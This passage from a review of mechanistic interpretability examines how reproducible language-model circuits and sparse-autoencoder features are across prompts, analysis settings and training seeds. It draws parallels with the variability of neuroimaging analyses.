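Restricting the prompts to one kind of problem worked better because it removed much of the interference from unrelated features. Ameisen and colleagues examined only the features that were active on at least ten of 10,000 addition problems. Most of the fixed connections between these features made sense. For example, features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 promoted answers ending in 5.

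*Query Circuits* also explains a single answer, but it uses the model's own components instead of a replacement. According to Franco and colleagues, it combines attribution scores from several paraphrases of the same question. This is closer to precision functional mapping than to a group average, because it combines repeated measurements of one case. It assumes that the model processes the paraphrases in the same way, but the families in Pythia-160M show that wording can matter.

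### Can differences between prompts predict errors?

If differences between prompts were only noise in the analysis, they should not predict which questions a model gets right. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 arithmetic problems and 13 models from six families. Each problem appeared in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

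The design resembles a functional localizer, and one of the study's senior authors, Evelina Fedorenko, helped develop the language localizer. The researchers first averaged attribution scores over the problems written in digits and kept the top 1% of MLP units as the model's "numeric circuit". For each problem written in words, they then added up the attribution scores of those units to get the problem's "loading", which measures how much the model relied on its numeric circuit for that problem.

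They based the scores on the model's answers rather than the correct ones. For "forty-four plus twenty-two", they compared the model's answer with the one it gave when "minus" replaced "plus", and found which units were responsible for the difference. Scores based on the correct answer would have shown which units could produce it, even when the model had given a different answer.

Problems that a model solved tended to have higher loadings. The correlation between loading and correctness was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. Among those models, the median correlations were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. Even at 0.38, loading explains only about 14% of the variance in correctness.

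Low loadings were more informative than high ones. When a model barely used its numeric circuit, it almost always gave a wrong answer. It was more likely to be right when it used the circuit, but it could still fail for other reasons.

The researchers also compared loading with simpler predictors of correctness in Llama-3.1-8B. Loading did at least as well as two probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness about as well as loading in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. Adding loading to the other measures still improved the predictions in all three languages.

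An averaged circuit is useful as a reference. De Varda and colleagues measured how far each problem departed from the numeric circuit, without assuming that the circuit described every problem. This works only if the model is good at the problems that define the reference. Circuits found on numeric problems that the models could not solve did not predict performance in other formats.

De Varda and colleagues cannot yet explain why loading predicts accuracy. Their circuits are sets of units, and two problems can engage the same units even when the model carries out a different calculation for each.

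## Telling different mechanisms from different analyses

Two circuits can share few edges even when the model works the same way in both cases. A difference between two maps is therefore evidence of different mechanisms only after researchers have ruled out three other explanations.

| Why the maps differ | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different systems | The two brains, models or kinds of prompt really do the task differently | Each circuit repeatedly fails on the other's inputs |
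| Noisy estimate | The result depends on which data happened to go into it | Repeat the same analysis on fresh data of the same kind |
| Different analysis | The result depends on the analyst's choices | Analyse the same data with other reasonable settings |
| Several structures for one job | More than one set of parts is enough to produce the behaviour | Swap the circuits, then disable the alternatives separately and together |

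The explanations can overlap. Suppose that either of two edges, A and B, is enough for a model to copy a word. A pruning method that tests A first removes it, because B is enough, and then keeps B. A method that tests B first keeps A instead. The two circuits have a Jaccard overlap of 0, yet each works on every prompt. Disabling only one of the edges in the full model doesn't affect the copying, but disabling both stops it.

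### One dataset, 70 teams

Brain researchers have measured how much the choice of analysis matters. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people, who had accepted or refused gambles with an equal chance of winning one sum or losing another. Every team tested the same nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex falls as the possible loss grows. No two teams chose the same sequence of analysis steps.

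For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant effect, and for three others about 6% did. For the remaining five, 21% to 37% did. If 30% of the teams report an effect, two teams picked at random disagree about 43% of the time.

The people, scans and hypotheses were the same for every team, so only the analyses could produce these disagreements. Many of them arose at the last step. Before applying a significance threshold, many teams had closely correlated maps, even when they later drew opposite conclusions. The study therefore supports publishing maps without a threshold and reporting the results of several reasonable analyses. Agreement between teams does not prove a result right, because the teams may share a mistake, just as high test-retest reliability does not make a measurement valid.

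### Different parts, same function

In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued that degeneracy, the ability of structurally different elements to do the same job, is widespread in biology. It differs from redundancy, in which identical copies do the same job. The genetic code, for example, is degenerate because several different triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid.

Three years later, Astrid Prinz and colleagues found extensive degeneracy in a small neural circuit. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell network that produces a rhythm in the stomach of lobsters and crabs, varying the properties of the cells and the strengths of their connections. Hundreds of thousands of versions produced rhythms like those of real animals, and some of these versions had cells and connections that were very different from one another.

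Averaging degenerate networks can produce a network that doesn't work. Suppose a rhythm appears only if the strengths of two connections multiply to 4. Strengths of 1 and 4 work, and so do 4 and 1, but their averages are 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25.

Whether two such networks have the same mechanism depends on the question. A researcher can treat them alike when predicting the normal rhythm, but has to distinguish them when predicting the effect of a drug that blocks the first connection.

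### Circuits that seemed to specialise

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different-looking circuits in language models do different things. In their copying task, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from the same frequency band, so they were about equally common in the model's training data. The bands ran from about 2 to about 100 occurrences per million tokens. A fifth condition mixed the bands in natural proportions. The researchers matched word length across bands because rare words tend to be longer.

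The rule for solving the task is the same for rare and common words, but the circuits differed. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words tended to have more edges. Circuits from the same band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands in all five models, and the gap was statistically clear each time:

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
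| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits extracted for different word-frequency bands overlap by 0.37, while two circuits extracted for the same band overlap by only 0.39. Nearly all of the mismatch between bands therefore comes from the extraction. Someone who extracted only one circuit per band might wrongly conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

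#### Do the extra edges do anything special?

To find out whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. If the added edges did something specific to rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. The researchers calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

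In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one point. Across the five models, transfer efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%. Only about 1% of the supposedly specific edges appeared in all three extractions for their condition.

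In Pythia-1.4B, the edges shared by all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But the edges shared by at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M parameters. This is likely because some edges are interchangeable. If each condition's circuit contains only one of them, the set shared by all five may contain none.

In another test, which did not depend on the circuits, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the end of one prompt with the state from a second prompt. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. But the models settled on rare words in later layers than common ones.

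In Pythia-1.4B, however, circuits found on common words scored 72% on rarer words, compared with about 83% for circuits found on the rarer words themselves. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the others. When they repeated the study with a grammar task, choosing between "is" and "are", circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency was still 94% to 99%.

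#### Could the tests have found a real difference?

Failing to find specialisation is little evidence that it is absent if the method could not have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues so built a case in which they knew the answer. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

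Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling attention heads harmed copying but not the table, while disabling MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers then ran the same circuit analysis on those six. Repeated circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's test prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and transfer efficiency was about −6%, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

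The control shows that the method can detect two widely separated routes in a small model. It is weaker evidence that the method can detect subtle differences in larger models. The researchers estimate that the transfer test has an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if that advantage is at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. This estimate assumes that the 15 comparisons per model are independent, which is not quite true.

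The test detected an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this advantage comes from replacing the edges outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But zeros reduced the three largest models to near-chance performance, leaving almost nothing to measure. With average activations, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in those three models it was numerically larger, at roughly 5 to 7 points. The evidence therefore does not rule out a little specialisation, but any specialisation is small compared with what the edges contribute to every band.

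The analysis also gives each edge one score for the whole prompt. Two bands could use the same edge at different positions, or use different features within one component, without changing the results.

The study supports extracting a circuit several times before comparing conditions, and Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five extractions for models with a billion parameters or more. It also supports testing each circuit on the other conditions while keeping only the selected edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. Doing so raised the accuracy of the fully shared edges in Pythia-1.4B by 85 percentage points, and under such a lenient test almost any two circuits would seem to do the same job.

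### 15,840 ways to analyse one behaviour

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method almost fixed and changed the words. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, instead studied one model on one task and varied the method's settings across thousands of combinations. Because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation.

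The study used GPT-2 small and the Mary and John sentences. It varied seven choices, including the discovery objective, the method of replacing activations, the evaluation metric and the size threshold. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced an acceptable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour lies and how many components it involves.

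The main result is a flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different statements. If six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late layers, 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 53%. Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is in early layers and spread over many components. The next, from 28%, was that it is in late layers and in few components.

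A flip rate depends partly on how many versions a statement can have, and this one had nine. Mahale also tested a simpler statement with only two versions, intended for people affected by a system's decisions. It flipped in 39.5% of pairs, about as often as two of the 70 brain-imaging teams would contradict each other on a disputed hypothesis.

#### How much comes from circuit size?

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing small circuits with large ones. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the real circuits contain some consistent information about location.

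The settings also differ in quality. A third of the accepted circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits gave the right answer about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. A careful analyst would reject such a circuit, so 73.2% probably overstates how often two careful analysts would disagree. But even among circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 edges, more than half of the pairs disagreed.

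Keeping the sampled prompts fixed had almost no effect, lowering the flip rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. An analyst who only repeated the analysis with new prompts would therefore get similar statements and miss most of the disagreement.

Mahale proposes that anyone filing an explanation should list the defensible settings, publish the rule that turns circuits into statements, and report the share of settings that support the most common statement. For GPT-2 small, that share is 41%, so the explanation falls far short of even the most lenient requirement Mahale considered, 80%. Although a regulator doesn't have to decide which setting is correct, someone has to decide which settings are defensible, and the results depend heavily on that decision.

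### Why the two studies disagree about function

The median pair of Mahale's circuits shared only 4% of its edges. This might not matter if the circuits performed the same function, as the Pythia circuits seemed to. Mahale argues that they don't, because agreement between circuits on which sentences they got right was barely above chance.

| | Word-frequency study | Analysis-settings study |
|---|---|---|
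| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and sampled prompts | Seven analysis choices |
| Edges per circuit | About 390 to 4,000 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Circuit accuracy | 80% to 97% above 70M | About 51% to 95%, rising with size |
| Test of function | Accuracy on other conditions | Being right on the same sentences |

The measures of function differ most. Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

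κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 95% of sentences and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of sentences. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then 0, even though both circuits do the task well. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of sentences overall, with a kappa of 0.015. Agreement rose to 92% among the most accurate circuits, but kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size.

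Bayat Makou and colleagues also calculated kappa. In models above 70M parameters, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. By Mahale's standard, even repeated circuits for the same words would not be interchangeable. Two circuits can perform equally well on every kind of input without making the same mistakes, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

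Those mistakes may also reveal little about the model. GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name, and the larger Pythia models rarely fail at copying, so most of the errors appear only when researchers cut away the rest of the model. A low kappa then shows that the cuts damaged the model in different ways, but not that the intact model has several mechanisms.

Kappa is also meaningful only if both circuits were tested on the same sentences. In Mahale's study, the random seed determined which prompts the analysis used, and in the Pythia study, each repeated extraction had its own test set. If a comparison paired one circuit's answers with another circuit's answers to different sentences, kappa would be near zero however similar the circuits were.

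Circuit size also affects kappa. Many of Mahale's smallest circuits performed barely above chance, and two circuits at chance will have a kappa of about 0. But kappa was also low among large, accurate circuits, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

A fairer test would take circuits from many settings, keep those of similar size that perform the task well, and try each one on the same new kinds of sentence. Until someone does this, the Pythia results support the claim that circuits for different word frequencies do the same job, but they do not show that circuits found by very different methods do.

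### Noise, bias and more than one right answer

Some of the variation between circuits is sampling error. Suppose two edges have true average attribution scores of 0.12 and 0.10, and each edge's scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 prompts, the weaker edge will rank above the stronger one about 39% of the time, if their scores are independent. With 10,000 prompts, this happens about 0.2% of the time. A circuit contains every edge above some cutoff, so edges near the cutoff will be included for some samples of prompts and not for others.

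According to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), Maxime Méloux and colleagues found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that circuits from the method EAP-IG changed markedly even when they just paraphrased the prompts. The work by Méloux and colleagues supports treating a circuit as an estimate and reporting how much it varies, as researchers would for any other statistic.

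More data cannot correct a systematic error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the error that comes from computing attribution scores with a linear approximation of the model's response. Suppose the output is the square of an activation, and patching raises the activation from 1 to 2. The output rises by 3, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the attribution score is 2 no matter how many times the measurement is repeated.

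Zhang and Wang correct most of this error by also measuring how the gradient changes along the way:

corrected score = gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change²

In the example, the curvature is 2, so the corrected score is 2 + 1 = 3. In a real model, the curvature has to include everything after the patched component. The component's own curvature was almost unrelated to the error. Researchers can divide the size of the correction by the size of the original score to find suspect scores, then use extra computation on those.

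#### Several correct explanations

Even a perfect measurement may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to let them check every candidate explanation. As Bayat Makou and colleagues describe it, the networks calculated simple logical functions, and many explanations met the field's usual criteria. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match one network. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size.

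A network could compute "exactly one of A and B is true" in at least two ways. It could check whether A or B is true and then rule out the case where both are, or it could look for A without B and for B without A. Both methods are right in all four possible cases, so researchers can't tell them apart from behaviour alone. They also have to intervene on the intermediate steps, and in the tiny networks more than one algorithm still fit the results after they did.

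These results make it risky to write about "the" circuit for a task. They are a reason to report the alternatives and to say what further evidence, if any, favours one of them.

### Guarantees and their limits

Anani and colleagues offer a way to remove the edges that depend on a few prompts. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. **Delete prompts at random.** Drop each prompt with a fixed probability p and find a circuit from the rest. Repeat this 1,000 times.
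2. **Count the votes.** For each edge, calculate how often it appears in the circuit.
3. **Decide or abstain.** Include the edge if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 95%. Exclude it if the share of runs without it is above τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the edge out.

They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, each decision to include or exclude an edge stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts, where

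r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a single change. To cover five changes at the same threshold, the procedure must delete about 89% of the prompts in each run, which requires a large dataset. The 1,000 runs take about 2.4 times as long as a single run, because the software can reuse most of the calculations.

On the Mary and John sentences, GPT-2 small reached full accuracy with 12.9% of its edges, but needed 30% when ordinary EAP-IG selected them. On a task that requires choosing a year later than the one in the prompt, it needed 1% and 4%, respectively. Many of the edges that ordinary EAP-IG selects are therefore unnecessary for the task.

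The guarantee covers changes to the prompts, but not changes to the metric, the discovery method or the way of replacing activations, which caused most of the disagreement in Mahale's study. It also does not show that a circuit is the only one that works. If edges A and B can each perform the same function and each gets half of the votes, the procedure abstains on both and leaves out a function that the model needs. The fully shared edges in the Pythia circuits had a similar weakness. Researchers should therefore also test how well a stable circuit performs.

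#### High overlap from a single method

Circuits can look very stable when little changes between analyses. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, software that brings together many discovery methods. They ran EAP-IG on two tasks in six models from different families, changing only the seed that selects the data. Circuits for the same model and task had average overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92.

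These figures come from three seeds and count whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and a model has far fewer of these than edges. The circuits were also large. Seth and colleagues report the size for a Llama model, where the same setting kept 371 of 528 components, or 70%. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54. The real overlaps are clearly higher, but they are not comparable with the 0.39 for edges in Pythia-1.4B, where each circuit contained about 3% of the graph.

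Changing the method had a much larger effect. Seth and colleagues treated 15 attention heads as the standard circuit for the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, and compared them with the 15 highest-scoring components from each of six methods. Three related attribution methods each recovered nine or ten of the heads. Another method, CD-T, recovered none, although its circuit did well on both tests of faithfulness. Li and Subramani's low overlap between two scoring methods fits this pattern. Repeating one method with new data measures sampling noise, but finding out how much the result depends on the method requires comparing methods.

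#### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Most of these comparisons rely on faithfulness scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether these scores can identify the better of two circuits. Measuring faithfulness involves replacing everything outside a circuit, which also changes the inputs to the parts that remain. A circuit may score well because it performs well on these altered inputs rather than because it resembles what the intact model does.

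Geng and colleagues compared circuits of equal size from four discovery methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts. They also made variants of the published circuit for the later-year task by randomly swapping some of its edges for edges outside it. Among pairs of these variants, this happened in 4.4% when they replaced activations with values from other prompts and in 53.4% when they used zeros. In 96 of 100 selected cases where the worse circuit had scored better, restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the ranking.

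Their own standard has a related weakness, because they replaced the rest of the model with values from other prompts when judging how well a circuit matched the model's answers. But the difference between zeros and other replacements is large enough to justify repeating a transfer test with more than one kind of replacement, and being cautious about results that appear only with zeros.

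## Models trained from different random seeds

Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small usually don't know whether it would exist in a model trained from another seed, as *Position* (2026) points out. To check, they need several models trained with the same recipe from different seeds, and a way to decide which parts of one model correspond to which parts of another.

### Why component numbers carry no meaning

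An example network has one input x, two neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies x by its input weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network multiplies the value from each neuron by an output weight and adds the two products.

| | Input weights | Output weights | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 3 | −3 |
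| Network 2 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Average of the two | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In network 1, the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, so the output always equals the input, x. Network 2 has the same two neurons in the opposite order and also outputs x. But averaging each weight in network 1 with the weight in the same position in network 2 gives a network whose weights are all zero, so it outputs 0 for every input.

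The same holds for the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks and for the attention heads within a layer. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have about 479 million possible orders, and the model behaves the same in all of them. Training doesn't favor any one order, so a head's number is arbitrary.

Averaging over unaligned networks can destroy the function, whereas averaging over imperfectly aligned brains only blurs the map, because brains share a rough anatomy. Layers are an exception to this lack of alignment between networks because they run in a fixed sequence, so Trott treats a head's layer as potentially meaningful.

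### Five ways for circuits to correspond

If researchers can't match parts across models by number, they need other criteria. Trott proposes five and tests two of them on a very simple component, the attention head that attends to the previous token.

| Criterion | What matches | Result for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job the components do | Not tested by intervention |
| Development | When they appear in training | Close match |
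| Position | Their layer or relative depth | Limited match |
| Relations | How they interact with other components | Not tested |
| Configuration | The geometry of their weights or activations | Not tested |

Trott examined Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size, at 16 points in training. Trott ran them on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For every attention head, Trott calculated the average share of each token's attention that goes to the token just before it, then tracked the highest average in each model over training.

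In all four sizes, this score began to rise at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' positions varied more across seeds than the curves did. In Pythia-14M, for example, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

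The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Any two curves that stay near zero and then rise at about the same step will correlate strongly. The curves also follow whichever head scores highest at each checkpoint, so they would look the same if one head took over from another. And Trott measured only where the heads attend, which does not show that the model uses them.

Other abilities follow a similar schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentence structure, from the internal vectors of Pythia models. Across seeds and model sizes, the classifiers began to improve around step 1,000 of the Pythia models' training and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000.

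Models trained from different seeds can learn on the same schedule and still become less alike. Agreement between seeds on individual test answers peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 as the models learned more. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the models agreed early on because they all started with the same wrong answers.

### Equal accuracy, different insides

Mehrer and colleagues found in 2020 that image-recognition networks with different starting weights also diverge during training. Their ten networks represented images most similarly after the first pass through the data, and less similarly as their accuracy improved. Changing the starting weights affected the representations about as much as training on separate sets of photographs from the same categories.

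The networks differed mainly in how they arranged images within each category. In the last layer, their arrangements of the ten image categories shared 88% of their variance, but their arrangements of individual images shared only 44%.

Training choices affected the result. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the 44% to about 65%.

Mehrer and colleagues compared representations, and similar representations can come from different calculations. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. They studied modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Both of the main algorithms place the numbers around a circle:

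- **Clock** turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.
- **Pizza** finds the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line reveals the answer.

Unlike the other algorithm, Pizza can't tell which answer is right when the two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on the line for every possible answer. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks used several at once.

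Few individual neurons recur across language models trained from different seeds. Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five such GPT-2 models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. The remaining neurons may still do the same work collectively, because two models can divide a job among their neurons in different ways.

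#### Matching attention heads

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for attention heads. They trained 26 small language model designs, most of them 50 times each. For each head in one model, they looked in the same layer of another model for the head with the most similar attention pattern on a set of prompts. They called the average similarity of these best matches the head's stability.

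Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, average stability was close to 1 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. This may be partly because heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, so almost any of them is a good match, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive.

Training with weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, made attention heads clearly more stable across seeds in the deeper models and barely changed how well the models predicted text. Differences between seeds therefore depend partly on the training recipe, and a figure from one recipe may not apply to another.

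Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, which combines the outputs of all the components, was more similar across seeds than the heads were. They measured its similarity differently, so the two figures are hard to compare, but the result fits the idea that different sets of heads can produce similar combined outputs.

### One head in some models, five in another

Attention patterns do not reveal which heads a model depends on. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ten training runs of Pythia-160M, using the Mary and John task.

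The researchers took pairs of prompts with different correct answers. As the model processed the first prompt, they replaced the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs from the second prompt. If the model switched to the second prompt's answer, those heads carried the answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads that caused this switch in more than 90% of 1,000 prompt pairs.

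| Smallest set of heads that carried the answer | Training runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (a smaller set of 3 or 4 may exist) | 1 |

All ten runs were 91% to 99% accurate. Yet by these counts, two runs picked at random would need the same number of heads only 22% of the time.

Some of this variation comes from the cutoff. If the best head works on 91% of prompts in one model and 89% in another, the first model needs one head and the second needs at least two, even though the two models are almost the same. But the cutoff can't explain the extremes. The best single head worked on 99.4% of prompts in one run and only 23.6% in another.

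Two models can also run the same algorithm with different numbers of heads. For example, three heads in one model may split the copying that a single head does in another. Zhong and colleagues had stronger evidence of different mechanisms because they worked out what the networks calculated.

Models trained from different seeds sometimes agree. He et al. tested five models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained with the same recipe from different seeds. Each model needed exactly two attention heads for this task, and only one pair in each was enough. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small, in which researchers worked out the standard circuit for the task, needed three, so it may be slightly unusual even among models with the same architecture.

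#### Changes within one training run

He and colleagues also followed the runs over time. In the run they examined most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set of heads they found grew from one to five, changing size 12 times between successive checkpoints.

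One model therefore changed during training about as much as the ten finished models differed from one another. If the researchers had stopped training earlier, the same run might have been at the other end of the table. A comparison of final checkpoints cannot separate stable differences between seeds from changes that were still under way.

Brain researchers handle the same problem by scanning each person several times. Researchers who study seeds could compare several late checkpoints from each run to see whether two from the same run are more alike than two from different runs. Mehrer and colleagues' image networks stayed distinct in this way late in training, but the Pythia results suggest that researchers can't assume the same for circuits in language models.

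### When the measuring tool has its own seed

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model can also learn different features, because each has its own random seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both had about 32,000 features and received the same data in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. An algorithm paired each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back. They counted a pair as shared only if the two detecting vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two writing vectors did too.

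Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear interpretations, so a second autoencoder may not find a feature even if its description is convincing.

#### How bad is the disagreement?

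In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied that autoencoders can be much more consistent. They reported that the TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, scored 0.80 on language-model activity. But this score is the average similarity of matched features rather than the share that match well. If half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% would pass a cutoff of 0.7.

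The two teams also disagree about the TopK design. Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than an older design. Song and colleagues found it much better at recovering known features from artificial data, scoring 0.97 against 0.63. But in that test they gave the autoencoder the correct number of features, which nobody knows for a real language model.

In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement between autoencoders. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features recurred either almost always or almost never. Removing many of the unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction of the model's activity, while removing far fewer stable features did much more.

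Although individual unstable features did not recur, as a group they covered similar sets of directions in every autoencoder. Similarly, two surveyors would record the same positions in a field with different numbers if one measured distances north and east and the other used axes turned by 30 degrees. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that autoencoders often make this kind of arbitrary choice of axes, so an unstable feature can reflect real structure even if it is not a natural unit.

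An autoencoder can also perform well before its features have settled. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. One trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference's features. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

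#### Separating the tool from the model

Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on each of two language models, and the two autoencoders share 40% of their features. If two autoencoders trained on the same model share only 42%, nearly all of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders. The researcher therefore needs to train several autoencoders per model and compare the overlap within models with the overlap between them. Features from different models use different coordinates, so the researcher also has to match them by the texts that activate them or learn a transformation between the two models' coordinates.

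Starting every autoencoder from the same seed can create agreement unrelated to the language model, so it would not solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection. They think this probably influenced the results of another study, which had matched features between neighbouring layers.

### How many seeds does a claim need?

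Finding a mechanism in one model is enough to show that the training recipe can produce it. Comparing two models trained from different seeds can show that the recipe doesn't always produce it, provided that the difference between them is larger than the error of the analysis. Claims about all or nearly all runs require more than two models.

Suppose a researcher finds the mechanism in all n seeds tested. With 95% confidence, the share of runs that lack it is at most

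1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeds tested, all with the mechanism | Largest plausible share of runs without it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |

Finding the mechanism in all ten seeds is still compatible with a training recipe that fails to produce it in a quarter of runs. Showing that most runs produce it takes less evidence. Five out of five seeds is enough at the usual significance level, as is nine out of ten, but eight out of ten is not quite enough.

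Researchers should also say whether their claim covers everything the training recipe produces or only successful training, since only a claim about successful training can reasonably leave out runs that went wrong. In the two unusual runs of Pythia-410M, statistics of the weights departed from the normal sequence long before test scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify such runs from the weights, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

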